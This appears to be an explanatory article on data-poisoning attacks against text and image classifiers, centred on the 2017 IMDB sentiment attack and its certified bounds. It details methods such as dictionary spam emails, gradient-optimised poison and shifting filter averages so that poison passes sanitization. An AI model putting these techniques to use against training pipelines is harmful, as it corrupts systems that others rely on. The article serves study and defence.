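# Data poisoning of text classifiers: the IMDB sentiment attack and what followed

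## What data poisoning is, and what was known before 2017

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts a machine-learning model by adding or changing some of the examples it learns from. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) added crafted reviews, equal to 3% of the original number, to a public collection of film reviews from the website IMDB. This raised a sentiment classifier's error rate on new reviews from 12% to 23%, even though a filter removed outlying reviews before training. The classifier was a linear support vector machine (SVM), a simple model that gives every word a weight and adds the weights up, so the result does not show whether deep neural networks share the weakness.

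### How the classifier scores a review

A sentiment classifier sorts texts into positive and negative. To build one, an engineer needs a training set of correctly labeled texts and a training algorithm, which searches for the model settings that fit those labels best. The test error is the share of mistakes the finished model makes on a test set, which contains texts not used in training. The IMDB training and test sets each hold 25,000 reviews. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) reports a test error of 11.9% for a linear SVM trained only on clean data, meaning examples that no attacker has supplied or altered.

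The model receives each review as a bag of words, a list with one number for every word in the vocabulary. Each number records whether, or how often, that word occurs in the review. The list doesn't record word order. The IMDB vocabulary has 89,527 distinct words, so each review becomes a list of 89,527 numbers, nearly all of them zero.

If x is that list and θ is the list of weights, one per word, then the score of a review is ⟨θ,x⟩, the sum of each word's count times its weight. The classifier labels a review positive if its score is above zero and negative if it is below. For example, if training has produced the weights +0.9 for "funny", −0.2 for "but" and −0.4 for "slow", the review "funny but slow" scores 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.3 and is labeled positive. "Slow but funny" has the same word counts, so it also scores 0.3, though most readers would consider it more favorable.

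The hinge loss measures how badly an SVM's weights fit a training example. It is max(0, 1 − y⟨θ,x⟩), where y is +1 for a positive label and −1 for a negative one. If "funny but slow", which has a score of 0.3, is labelled positive, its loss is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, because the score is on the right side of zero but short of the margin of 1 at which the loss becomes zero. If it is labelled negative, its loss is 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, and this would grow without limit as the score moved further to the wrong side. The training algorithm picks the weights that minimise the average loss over the training set plus a penalty on large weights, known as regularisation.

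Suppose an attacker adds the review "funny but slow" to the training set with a negative label. The algorithm can reduce the loss of 1.3 by lowering the weights of the three words. If it lowers each weight by 0.1, the review's score falls from 0.3 to 0, and any other review that uses "funny" once scores 0.1 lower because of that word, including reviews the attacker has never read. One planted review among 25,000 has almost no effect, but several hundred that shift the weights in the same direction can have a noticeable effect, and the attacker can choose the words to make each review's effect larger.

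### The attacker's goal, powers, knowledge and budget

A poisoning result means little without its threat model, the set of assumptions about who is attacking and with what. The goal is the first choice to settle. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, distinguish three:

- In an indiscriminate attack, also called an availability attack, the attacker wants the model to fail on ordinary inputs in general. The IMDB attack belongs here. It resembles a denial of service, since people stop using a classifier that is wrong too often.
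- In a targeted attack the attacker wants errors only on particular inputs or a small group of them, say the reviews of one film, and prefers that everything else go on working.
- In a backdoor attack the attacker plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. A traffic-sign classifier with a backdoor might read stop signs correctly until one turns up with a certain sticker on it, and then report a speed limit.

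A model owner with a trustworthy test set will notice a successful indiscriminate attack because it raises the test error, but checking test error can miss a targeted attack or a backdoor.

Attackers also differ in what they can do to the data. Some can add examples, some can alter existing ones, and some can only change labels, which is called label flipping. Steinhardt and colleagues consider only attackers who add examples, because working systems constantly take in new product reviews, user feedback or insurance claims, whereas altering stored records requires breaking into the system. An attacker may only need to open an account to add data. Cinà and colleagues cite two real cases. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations with the public and picked up offensive statements, and a group of extremists submitted mislabelled pictures of wheeled ovens to plant an antisemitic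 result in Google's image search.

An attacker's control over the labels matters as much as control over the text. On a review site, the person who writes a review usually also gives the star rating, so an attacker can pair any text with any rating. Where trusted staff assign the labels, the attacker must submit examples that harm the model even when labeled correctly, which security researchers call a clean-label attack.

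Attackers also differ in whether they know the clean training data, the learning algorithm, the test set, and the defender's filter. Filtering out suspicious-looking examples before training is called data sanitization, and the examples that a filter would let through form its feasible set. Steinhardt and colleagues assume the attacker knows the clean data and the defender's whole procedure, including the filter. Koh and colleagues assume it also knows the test set.

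No real attacker is likely to have all of this. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) call knowledge of the training data "generally, an unrealistic assumption" but make it anyway. One reason to do so is a rule of cryptography that Auguste Kerckhoffs set down in 1883, which says that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Secrets leak, and a determined attacker can often work out the details from outside. Another reason is that an attacker without the training set can collect similar data, train a substitute model and design the poison against that. Cinà and colleagues report that such poison often works on the real target too. Finally, a defence that holds against a fully informed attacker will also hold against a less informed one with the same powers and budget, so researchers who test against the first don't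 need to test against the second.

Assuming that the attacker knows the training data and the filter is cautious when judging a defence, but it exaggerates the danger to a deployed system. A perfectly informed attacker achieved figures such as 23%, and one who had to guess at the data and the filter should expect less from the same number of reviews. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) reports a survey of 271 AI practitioners, whose answers showed that outsiders' access to training data and models is often restricted. The study calls the usual threat models "too generous" to the attacker and singles out poisoning research for assuming that attackers can alter impractically large shares of the data.

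The attacker's budget is the poisoned fraction ε, the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. With 25,000 clean reviews, ε = 3% means 750 added reviews. These make up slightly less than 3% of the final training set, because the total has grown to 25,750. An attacker could plausibly control 750 fake accounts. Results at ε = 30% assume a much less plausible attacker, who writes nearly a quarter of a company's training data.

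### A limit on every learning algorithm

The theory of poisoning is older than the practice. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical model of learning from examples, and a year later he added to the model an adversary who tampers with the examples. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1988, journal version 1993), Kearns and Li studied how much tampering any learning algorithm could survive. In their setting, the adversary gets to replace each example with probability β. It has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distribution of the data and the internal state of the learning algorithm.

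Let α be the error that the user is willing to accept, on positive and on negative examples alike. Kearns and Li proved that an algorithm can guarantee an error below α, whatever the data look like, only if

β < α / (1 + α).

For α = 10%, the right-hand side is 9.1%. According to the paper, anyone who wants 90% accuracy must keep the bad examples below about 10%. The condition is simpler in terms of the budget ε. If there are ε times as many poisoned examples as clean ones, they make up ε/(1 + ε) of the mixture, and substituting this for β reduces the condition to ε < α. So when ε is 3%, no algorithm can guarantee a test error of 3% or less.

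The proof constructs two worlds that no algorithm can tell apart. Suppose there are two rare kinds of film review, quirky and solemn. In world A, quirky reviews are positive and solemn ones are negative; in world B, the reverse is true. All other reviews are plainly positive or plainly negative in both worlds. The adversary has a budget of 10%, so it can add 100 reviews to every 1,000 genuine ones. In world A, the genuine positive reviews are 900 plain and 100 quirky, and the adversary adds 100 solemn reviews labelled positive. In world B, they are 900 plain and 100 solemn, and the adversary adds 100 quirky ones. Both worlds then have the same positive training data, with 900 plain, 100 quirky and 100 solemn reviews. The adversary adds the missing kind to the negative reviews in the same way. Because the two training sets are identical, the algorithm can only guess which world the data came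 from, and if it guesses wrong, it misclassifies every quirky and every solemn review, which is 10% of each class.

Neither more data nor a better algorithm would help, because the necessary information is gone. Kearns and Li contrast this result for malicious errors with earlier work by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird on labels that flip at random. When the errors are random, efficient algorithms can learn some kinds of rule accurately even as the share of wrong labels approaches one half.

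The theorem gives a lower bound on the error of even the best algorithm when the data are arranged to suit the adversary. A particular practical algorithm can do much worse, so the theorem does not explain the IMDB result, where a budget of 3% lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points. Kearns and Li also showed that, for any finite collection of candidate rules, picking the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples keeps the error below α as long as β stays under α/4, so the limit is about right up to a constant factor. But finding that rule may take impossibly long, and practical algorithms do not attempt it.

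The floor still holds in recent theory, but the attacker's exact powers matter. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compare Valiant's "malicious" adversary, who may corrupt a random subset of the examples, with a "nasty" one who reads the whole dataset before choosing which examples to corrupt. With unlimited computing time the difference is slight, because brute-force search reduces the error to a constant multiple of the noise rate against both. Fast algorithms that must work on any distribution of data also cope with both about equally well. On a single fixed distribution, however, the gap can be arbitrarily large. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Blanc and colleagues construct learning problems that a fast algorithm can solve at a given rate of malicious noise, but that no fast algorithm can learn to even 51% accuracy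 at a small fraction of that rate of nasty noise. An attacker who can choose which records to overwrite may therefore be far more dangerous than the share of corrupted records suggests, because they can destroy the records the algorithm most needs.

### The spam filter of 2008

Attacks on working security software began around 2006, with poisoned training data for systems that detect worms and network intrusions. Text followed two years later. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes learns from messages marked as spam or as good mail, and it sorts new messages into spam, good and "unsure". For each word w it computes a raw score

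N_G · N_S(w) / (N_G · N_S(w) + N_S · N_G(w)),

where N_S and N_G are the numbers of spam and good messages in training, and N_S(w) and N_G(w) count those that contain the word. The score is near 1 for words found mostly in spam. After some smoothing, SpamBayes combines the most telling word scores into a verdict on the whole message.

Nelson and colleagues assume an attacker with modest powers, who can write the body of an email but not its headers. They also assume that the victim correctly labels every attack email as spam. The attacker sends emails full of ordinary words, and once the filter has learned from them as spam, it counts those words against legitimate mail.

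The formula shows that poisoning changes the scores of rare words most, because they have few unpoisoned examples to offset the attack emails. In a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 good messages, a word that occurs in 50 good messages and 2 spam ones has a score of 0.04, a strong sign of good mail. After 101 attack emails containing the word are added, its score rises to 0.67. A more common word, found in 500 good messages and 20 spam ones, starts at the same score but rises only to 0.19.

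SpamBayes scores each word separately, and raising a word's score never makes a message look less like spam. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail would therefore do best with an email containing every word. Nelson and colleagues approximated this email with an English dictionary of 98,568 words, and then with the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups, which include slang and common misspellings. The Usenet version did more damage. With 101 attack emails in a training set of 10,000 messages, about 1%, the filter misclassified 36% of good mail, enough that most users would be better off without it.

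The 1% figure is a share of messages, and the researchers themselves point out that it understates how much text the attacker added. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the genuine mail combined, so each attack email was about 300 times as long as an average genuine message. A simple length limit would have stopped the attack in the form they tested.

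Nelson and colleagues also tried a targeted attack, in which the attacker tries to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attack emails need only include words likely to appear in the bid. An attacker who guessed 30% of the target's words changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. When the attacker guessed half the words, 100 attack emails against an inbox of 5,000 made the filter misclassify the target 32% of the time.

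Their main defence is called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. For every incoming training message, the defender trains one small filter with the message and another without it, then compares their results on a validation set of other labelled messages. If the message clearly worsens the results, the defender discards it. Nelson and colleagues used training samples of 20 messages and validation sets of 50, and averaged over five draws. Adding a dictionary email reduced the number of good messages the filter recognised correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while adding ordinary spam never reduced it by more than 4.4. With a threshold between these two values, RONI caught every attack email and rejected no harmless ones.

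RONI failed against the targeted attack because that attack affects one future email, which is not in the validation set, so the test cannot detect the damage. Its success against dictionary emails was partly due to the set-up, since one enormous message among 20 has an effect that is easy to measure. The researchers call the experiment preliminary, and they did not try attack emails that each do too little harm to reach the threshold. A second defence, which reset the filter's cut-off points after each training round, kept good mail out of the spam folder but marked almost all spam as "unsure".

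### One added image: the 2012 attack on SVMs

The dictionary attack needs no calculation, because adding more words to an attack email always strengthens the attack on SpamBayes. Attacking an SVM is less simple, because its weights are optimised jointly and the effect of a poisoned example depends on every other example in the training set. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov found a way to compute that effect. They tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits stored as 28-by-28-pixel images, using linear SVMs trained to distinguish pairs of digits (7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0).

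The attacker takes an ordinary image, such as a 7, and labels it as a 1, then trains the SVM with this image included and measures the hinge loss on a separate validation set. The gradient of that loss shows, for each of the image's 784 pixels, whether making it slightly darker or lighter would raise the loss. Biggio and colleagues derived a formula for this gradient. It works because a small change to one training example changes the SVM's solution smoothly, as long as the same training examples continue to determine the boundary between the classes. The attacker changes the image by a tiny step in the direction of the gradient, updates the SVM, and repeats until the loss stops rising.

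In the runs that Biggio and colleagues show, adding a single such image to a training set of 100 raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Much of this increase came from the optimisation, since mislabelling the starting image without optimising it did far less damage. The error kept rising steadily as more poisoned images were added. In the finished images, the lower stroke of the 7 has straightened so that it resembles a 1, and the bottom of the 9 has become rounder, like an 8.

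The training set had only 100 images, though, so a single image made up 1% of it. The headline numbers come from example runs, and results varied widely across the many runs that the researchers averaged. The experiments also included no filter to remove suspicious training data. For a linear SVM, the loss can grow without bound as the poisoned point moves away from the rest of the data, so the researchers had to limit by hand how far it could move. A defender who discards distant points would impose some of the same limit.

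Two of the limitations that Biggio and colleagues list are especially serious for text. First, the attacker must control the label, but in spam filtering the recipients usually decide what is spam. Second, the attacker must be able to turn the computed point back into a real object. A grid of pixel values is already an image, but no review can contain the word "funny" 0.3 times, so a method that moves in tiny steps does not carry over directly to bags of words.

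### Why the best attack is hard to find

The 2012 attack is a special case of a general problem with two levels. Write D_c for the clean data, D_p for the poison and F for the feasible set, the examples that the filter lets through. The attacker looks for the D_p that makes

test error of θ̂

as large as possible, with |D_p| = ε|D_c|, where

θ̂ = the weights θ with the smallest training loss on (D_c ∪ D_p) ∩ F.

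The attacker can influence the model's weights only by choosing data. The training algorithm then finds the weights that best fit the combined clean and poisoned data. The attacker's optimisation problem therefore contains the defender's, a structure mathematicians call bilevel optimisation. Steinhardt and colleagues describe such problems as intractable in general, and Koh and colleagues add that even step-by-step methods like the 2012 one are slow.

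Finding the best poison is hard partly because the attacker has to train a model to measure the effect of each candidate set, and train again after every change. The defender's training problem is easy because the hinge loss is convex in the weights, so any downhill path leads to the minimum. The attacker wants to maximize the trained model's error, which has many separate peaks as a function of where the poisoned points lie, and a method that always climbs will stop at the nearest one. Biggio and colleagues reported that the peaks they found were good, but they had no way to show that these were the highest.

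The number of values to choose adds to the difficulty. Biggio and colleagues optimised one image of 784 pixels at a time, even when they wanted several poisoned images. On the IMDB data, an attacker with a budget of 3% has 750 reviews to write and 89,527 word counts to set in each, or about 67 million numbers, all of which must be whole. Attacks that only flip labels are also hard to optimise. Cinà and colleagues note that finding the best set of labels to flip is NP-hard, meaning no fast exact method is known. If the defender fits a filter to the incoming data, the attacker must also account for how the poison changes which points the filter accepts.

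Researchers therefore use approximations. A successful attack shows that at least that much damage is possible, but a failed one may only have stopped at a poor local optimum. Before 2017, researchers usually tested a defence by running the known attacks against it. Steinhardt and colleagues objected that a defence can pass all of those tests and still fail against an attack that nobody has thought of yet.

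## The 2017 attack on the IMDB film reviews

Steinhardt and colleagues wanted to replace tests against known attacks with a computed limit on the damage any attack within a stated budget could do. They found a way to approximate this limit for linear classifiers protected by a simple filter. The same calculation produces a set of poisoned examples, so a defender gets both a working attack and a limit on how much damage a better one could do. On the IMDB reviews, the attack was strong, but the limit was loose.

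### The game and the two filters

Poisoning is modeled as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker adds εn examples to the n clean ones to make the trained model's loss on new examples high. The defender tries to keep that loss low by training a linear SVM only on the examples that lie inside the feasible set F.

Two filters define F, and both start from the average example of each class. Let μ₊ be the average list of word counts among positive reviews, μ₋ the average among negative ones, and μ_y the average for the class with label y. The sphere filter keeps an example (x, y) if

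‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y,

where ‖·‖ stands for straight-line distance and r_y is a radius that the defender chooses for each class. The slab filter keeps it if

|⟨x − μ_y, μ₊ − μ₋⟩| ≤ s_y.

This second quantity is how far x lies from its class average along the line joining the two class averages, multiplied by the distance between those averages. Displacement in any other direction does not affect it.

An example with two features instead of 89,527 shows the difference between the sphere and slab filters. Suppose the positive average is at (2, 0) and the negative average is at (−2, 0), with a sphere radius of 5 and a slab limit of 4, which allows a displacement of 1 along the line between the averages. A point at (−1, 0) with a positive label is three-quarters of the way to the negative average, but it is only 3 away from its own class average, so the sphere filter keeps it. The slab filter removes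 it because its slab value is 12, which is its displacement of 3 multiplied by the distance of 4 between the averages. A point at (2, 4) with a positive label passes both filters, because it is 4 away from its class average and its displacement is at right angles to the line.

The slab matters because, when examples have many features, the sphere alone lets an attacker move an example unusually far in a single direction. If there are 10,000 features and a typical clean example differs from its class average by 0.1 in each, its distance from the average is 0.1 × √10,000 = 10. The defender therefore needs a radius of about 10 to avoid discarding most of the clean data. An attacker can then place an example 10 away from the average in a single direction, a hundred times the normal variation there. The slab limits this shift in the direction that most obviously separates the classes.

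Koh and colleagues later measured what each filter contributes. Without some limit on distance, an attacker can change the model arbitrarily. The slab filter helped most clearly on MNIST-1-7, which contains the ones and sevens from the MNIST digits. Their attack had no appreciable effect there with both filters in place, but without the slab filter, 1% poisoned data raised the error from 0.7% to 4%.

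Both filters need the class averages. Steinhardt and colleagues begin with an oracle defence, which computes these averages from the clean data alone. No real defender has that information, but using the clean averages keeps F fixed whatever the attacker does, which makes the mathematics much simpler. The IMDB attack succeeded against this idealised filter.

### A limit that covers every attack

Let C(θ) be the average hinge loss of the weights θ on the clean training examples, P(θ) their average loss on the poisoned ones, and θ̂ the weights the defender ends up with. The attacker wants θ̂ to have a high loss on new data. The derivation replaces this loss, in steps, with a quantity that is easier to compute.

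1. The loss of θ̂ on new data is approximately C(θ̂), its loss on the clean training data. This is the first assumption: the dataset must be large enough for training and test performance to agree.
2. Hinge loss is never negative, so C(θ̂) ≤ C(θ̂) + εP(θ̂). The right-hand side is the total loss on clean and poisoned data together, divided by n.
3. That total is what the defender minimises in training, so it equals the minimum over θ of C(θ) + εP(θ). Here the second assumption comes in. A real filter also discards some unusual clean examples, and the derivation supposes that these outliers have little effect on the model.

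The most that an attacker can achieve, by this measure, is

M = max over D_p ⊆ F of min over θ of [C(θ) + εP(θ)].

The two-level problem has become a tug-of-war over one quantity, C(θ) + εP(θ), which the attacker pushes up and the defender pushes down.

The next step reverses the order in which the attacker and defender move. In M, the attacker chooses the poison first, and the defender then chooses weights to suit it. If the defender had to choose first, the attacker could tailor the poison to the weights, which can only help the attacker. So M is at most the minimum over θ of the maximum over D_p. When the loss is convex, the minimax theorem from game theory implies that the two values are essentially equal.

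With the weights fixed, the attacker's problem is easy. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so no set of poisoned examples does better than εn copies of the single feasible example with the highest loss. This gives

U(θ) = C(θ) + ε · max over (x, y) ∈ F of ℓ(θ; x, y),

where ℓ is the hinge loss. Every choice of θ yields a valid limit on M, and the θ with the lowest U(θ) yields the tightest. Nowhere does the argument list particular attacks. It covers them all because no poisoned example that passes the filter can have a higher loss than the worst feasible one.

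A limit on the average hinge loss also limits the error rate. Any misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so an average loss of 0.1 means that the model gets at most 10% of examples wrong. With all weights at zero, every example has a loss of exactly 1, and U(0) = 1 + ε, so a computed bound close to 1 gives no useful guarantee about accuracy.

The bound concerns only overall accuracy. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), a later work on certified defences, classes the 2017 result as a guarantee about average performance on data from the same source, not a guarantee that a particular prediction will survive. A bound of 10% would not identify which 10% of reviews the attacker could cause the classifier to get wrong.

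### The worst point behind the sphere filter

When the sphere is the only filter, a short formula gives the worst feasible example. The attacker wants y⟨θ,x⟩ to be as low as possible while x stays within distance r of the class average μ. The quickest way to lower it is to move directly against the weights, and a move of length r in that direction lowers it by r‖θ‖. The worst example therefore has loss

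1 − y⟨θ,μ⟩ + r‖θ‖.

If the model scores an average review correctly but without much confidence, with y⟨θ,μ⟩ = 0.5, and if r = 10 and ‖θ‖ = 0.5, the worst loss is 1 − 0.5 + 5 = 5.5. At ε = 3%, that loss adds 0.03 × 5.5 = 0.165 to the bound.

The defender can change that figure by choosing different weights. Suppose for simplicity that every clean review sits exactly at its class average, so that C(θ) = 0.5 and U(θ) = 0.665 for the weights above. Doubling the weights gives every clean review the full margin of 1, which reduces the clean loss to zero but raises the worst feasible loss to 10. At ε = 3%, the change helps the defender, because U falls to 0.3.

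At ε = 30%, the same doubled weights give U = 3, and the original ones give 2.15. Setting all the weights to zero gives the lowest value, U = 1.3. Making the model more confident on clean reviews now adds more potential loss from poison than it removes from the clean reviews, so the safest model by this measure is one that has learned nothing. With these invented numbers, the change happens at ε = 11%. A smaller radius, or a slab that blocks the attacker's preferred direction, would raise that threshold.

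### How the calculation produces an attack

To find weights with a low U(θ), Steinhardt and colleagues use an algorithm that alternates between the two players:

1. Start with all weights at zero.
2. Find the feasible example with the highest loss under the current weights. For each label this means pushing the score as far towards the wrong side as the filters allow, which is a convex problem, and then taking the worse of the two results.
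3. Compute U(θ), and remember it if it is the lowest so far.
4. Add the example to the poisoned set.
5. Adjust the weights by a small step that reduces C(θ) plus ε times the loss on the new example, and return to step 2.

After εn rounds, the lowest recorded value, U*, is the upper bound, and the collected examples are the attack. For IMDB at 3%, that means 750 rounds. Each round finds the example with the highest loss under the current weights, then adjusts the weights to accommodate it, so the next round searches against the new weights. As a result, no single choice of weights works well on the whole set of poisoned examples.

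The proof that this works is short. Let T be the number of rounds. In each of them the current weights incur a loss of U(θ), by construction, so their average loss over the whole run is at least U*. The small steps belong to a family of methods from the theory of online learning, which deals with decisions made one at a time against unpredictable data. These methods have a guarantee: over T rounds their average loss exceeds that of the best fixed weights by at most some amount δ, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T. But the average loss of the best fixed weights is just the minimum of C(θ) + εP(θ) over the collected poison. That is the training loss of a defender who falls victim to the attack. Putting these together gives

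U* − δ ≤ training loss under the collected attack ≤ M ≤ U*.

The middle inequality holds because M is the highest value over all feasible attacks, and the collected attack is one of them. One of the three conference reviewers of the paper by Steinhardt and colleagues at first doubted this inequality, because an algorithm that stops early may not have found either player's best strategy. The reviewer accepted it after a reply that the attack's value can't exceed the optimum, even if the attack isn't optimal.

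With enough rounds, then, the combined loss from the attack must come close to the bound, at least when the attacker can use the collected points as they are. But the combined loss includes the loss on the poison itself, so an attack can score well by planting examples that the model never fits, while the clean reviews remain nearly as well classified as before. Koh and colleagues identify this as a weakness at small ε. With little poison in the mixture, the learner may minimize the combined loss by leaving the loss on the poison high.

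Substituting training loss for test loss makes the attack faster because the method never has to solve the slow two-level problem. It was fast enough for a dataset as large as IMDB, where Koh and colleagues found a gradient attack in the style of Biggio and colleagues too slow to run. More recent work has returned to the original two-level problem for some models. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) keeps the defender's training problem in the calculation by including the conditions that its solution must satisfy, and derives global bounds on the damage to logistic regression, a close relative of the linear SVM. Gaps remain between those bounds and the best known attacks.

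### From fractions of words to 750 reviews

The reviews come from Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, which Andrew Maas and colleagues published in 2011. The dataset's notes, titled *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0* on the model- and data-sharing platform Hugging Face, explain how the collection works. A review counts as negative if its writer gave the film 4 stars or fewer out of 10 and positive if they gave it 7 or more, and the labelled sets leave out reviews in between. Positive and negative reviews are equally common, and no film contributes more than 30 reviews. No film appears in both the training set and the test set, so a classifier gains little by memorising the names of characters or actors. The clean error of 12% is therefore measured only on reviews with clearly positive or negative ratings, whereas a stream of real reviews would also include lukewarm ones.

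The notes also describe the word counts that come with the text. For example, the entry "0:7" means that the first word in the vocabulary, "the", occurs seven times. An attack on this dataset has to use that format, but the algorithm's worst feasible example usually doesn't fit it because it assigns fractional amounts to many words.

Steinhardt and colleagues first solved the problem with fractional word counts, then converted them to whole numbers by randomized rounding. If the solution calls for 0.3 occurrences of "funny", the attacker includes the word once with probability 0.3. A count of 2.6 becomes 3 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4. Any single review may differ greatly from the fractional solution, but over many reviews the average count of each word matches it, and the attack's effect on the classifier's weights depends on that average.

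Rounding word counts to whole numbers can push a review outside the sphere filter's radius. Consider 100 words that each have a count of 0.25. They contribute 100 × 0.0625 = 6.25 to the squared distance from zero, a distance of 2.5. After rounding, about 25 of the words appear once and the rest not at all, so the squared distance is about 25 and the distance about 5. Because the distance has doubled, a filter that would have accepted the fractional version may reject the rounded one. Steinhardt and colleagues allowed for this by optimising against a smaller radius than the defender's, so that the rounded reviews would still fit inside the defender's radius. This worked, but Koh and colleagues point out that it left the attacker with fewer options and made the attack weaker than it needed to be.

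Adding 750 poisoned reviews to the training data raised the test error from 12% to 23%. On the 25,000 test reviews, that is about 2,750 more mistakes, or nearly four for every review the attacker wrote. A site that used this classifier would mislabel an extra 11 of every 100 incoming reviews for as long as the model stayed in service.

The upper bound for IMDB was far above what the attack achieved, whereas the two matched closely on other datasets. This is partly because the bound allows fractional words, which no real review can contain, while the attack was limited to whole words and a tightened radius. The bound therefore could not certify that the classifier was safe or show how much worse than 23% the damage could get. Koh and colleagues later reached 29% with the same budget.

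### Why so few reviews do so much damage

Adding 3% poison raised the error rate by 11 percentage points, more than it could have if the learner had simply minimized the number of training reviews it misclassified. The training set contained 25,000 clean reviews and 750 poisoned ones. The weights that made the fewest mistakes on the clean reviews could make at most 750 more on the poisoned ones. If the learner chose other weights because they made fewer mistakes in total, those weights could make at most 750 more mistakes on the clean reviews, an increase of 3 percentage points. Koh and colleagues use this argument to conclude that the weakness lies in the loss function.

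Training an SVM minimizes hinge loss rather than the number of mistakes, and the hinge loss of a single example has no upper limit. A poisoned review with a loss of 5.5 adds as much to the training loss as eleven genuine reviews with a loss of 0.5 each, so the learner will accept worse scores on some genuine reviews to reduce it. The filter helps by limiting how far out a poisoned review can lie, and so how large its loss can be, but that limit is loose in a space with tens of thousands of word counts.

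Training the classifier to minimise its number of mistakes would remove this leverage, but even getting close to the minimum is hard in the worst case. As a compromise, Koh and colleagues suggest a loss that levels off. They add that this loss would be harder to minimise and would allow a new kind of attack, since poisoned data might steer training into a bad solution it could not escape.

### Two image datasets that held, until the filter moved

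Steinhardt and colleagues ran the same calculation on MNIST-1-7 and on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish. For Dogfish, the SVM works on 2,048 numbers that a neural network extracted from each photograph. On clean data, the SVM misclassifies 0.7% of the digits and 1.3% of the photographs.

Under the oracle defence, the attack had little effect on these datasets. At ε = 30%, which for MNIST-1-7 means about 3,900 added images, it raised the test error to at most 4% on either one. The upper bound was also low, which is stronger evidence than the failure of one attack because, subject to the two assumptions, it covers attacks that nobody tried. The words "certified" and "certificate" suggest a slightly stronger guarantee than that, and another reviewer of the paper by Steinhardt and colleagues warned that readers might take them in the strict sense they have in complexity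 theory.

The contrast with IMDB shows that a given amount of poison does not always cause the same amount of error. Koh and colleagues speculate that poisoning does more damage on text because text has more dimensions and because a linear model separates its classes less cleanly even before the attack.

The image datasets' resilience depended on the oracle. When the defender computed the class averages from the mixture of clean and poisoned data, as any real defender would have to, the attack on MNIST-1-7 at ε = 30% drove the test error to 40%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The model, the data and the kind of filter were the same as before.

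The two-feature example shows how an attacker manages this. Each class has 500 clean examples, with averages at (2, 0) for the positive class and (−2, 0) for the negative, and the filter uses a radius of 5 and a slab limit of 4. The attacker adds 300 copies of the point (−3.33, 5.33), all labeled positive. The copies would fail both of the oracle filter's tests, because they lie 7.5 away from the clean positive average and have a slab value of about 21. But a defender who computes the positive average from all 800 examples labeled positive, including the copies, gets (0, 2) instead of (2, 0). This turns the line between the class averages by 45 degrees. The line from the new positive average to the poisoned point is at right angles to it, so the point's slab value is zero. The point is also 4.7 away from the new average, just inside the radius. Every copy therefore passes both tests, despite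 being labeled positive and lying well on the negative side of the clean data.

The trick requires many copies of the poison. With 30 copies instead of 300, or ε = 3%, the positive average moves only to about (1.7, 0.3) and the line turns by less than 5 degrees, so both filters still reject the poison. Koh and colleagues observed the same dependence in their experiments. At ε = 30% on MNIST-1-7, a gradient attack that treated the filter as fixed added 1.1 percentage points to the error, and a version that kept recomputing the filter added 7.5. At 3% on the Enron dataset, a collection of spam and ordinary emails, recomputing the filter gained the attacker only a few percentage points. They also note that the slab is easier to displace than the sphere, which moves little, because the slab's direction depends on the difference between two averages.

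The 2017 attack did far better than 7.5 points because it optimized the poisoned points while accounting for how they would shift the filter. This is harder than working with a fixed feasible set because the points affect the filter they must pass. The constraints therefore contain products of unknowns, such as a point's position multiplied by an average that depends on that position. Steinhardt and colleagues turned this into a semidefinite program, which standard software can solve. Each product becomes a separate unknown, and the unknowns together must form a positive semidefinite matrix.

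When an attacker controls a large share of the data, a filter's performance under an oracle gives a defender little indication of how it will perform in use. A third of the reviewers urged Steinhardt and colleagues to give this finding more prominence. But an attacker with 30% of the data is an extreme case. At ε = 3%, with the filters fitted to the mixture, the later gradient attack by Koh and colleagues had no appreciable effect on MNIST-1-7, though it raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8%.

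These experiments assume that the attacker keeps all the poison inside the feasible set. With a fixed filter, this assumption does not weaken the attack, because a discarded example has no influence. But with a filter fitted to the mixture of clean and poisoned data, a poisoned example might still affect the filter by shifting the average before it is discarded. An attacker might also cause the filter to discard especially useful clean examples. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring this second possibility favours the defender.

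### How far the IMDB result reaches

The increase in error from 12% to 23% applies to one learner. The algorithm builds its poison around a particular loss function, limit on the size of the weights and filter, so a different model trained on the same 25,750 reviews might be largely unaffected. A reviewer fairly objected on these grounds to the claim that an attacker can drive "the IMDB dataset" to 23%, since a dataset has no error rate of its own. The reviewer also complained that the submitted draft did not report the filter thresholds and other settings, which matter a good deal because the filter's radius determines how much harm one example can do.

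The result also depends on the attacker knowing both the clean training data and the exact filter. Each round uses the data to compute C(θ) and the filter to find the worst example that would pass it.

The poisoned reviews are lists of word counts. The calculation that produces them ensures that the counts are non-negative whole numbers and that the filters accept the reviews, but it does not favour words that occur together in sentences. Koh and colleagues concede that such an example might correspond to no grammatical text and might look odd to a human reader. They justify this by saying that they are studying systems that take in too much data for people to inspect. An attacker could try to arrange the words into passable prose, but adding the necessary filler words would change the counts and weaken the effect. A moderator who read even a small sample of incoming reviews would probably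 notice several hundred reviews made up of unconnected words, and a program that checked for fluent English might notice them too.

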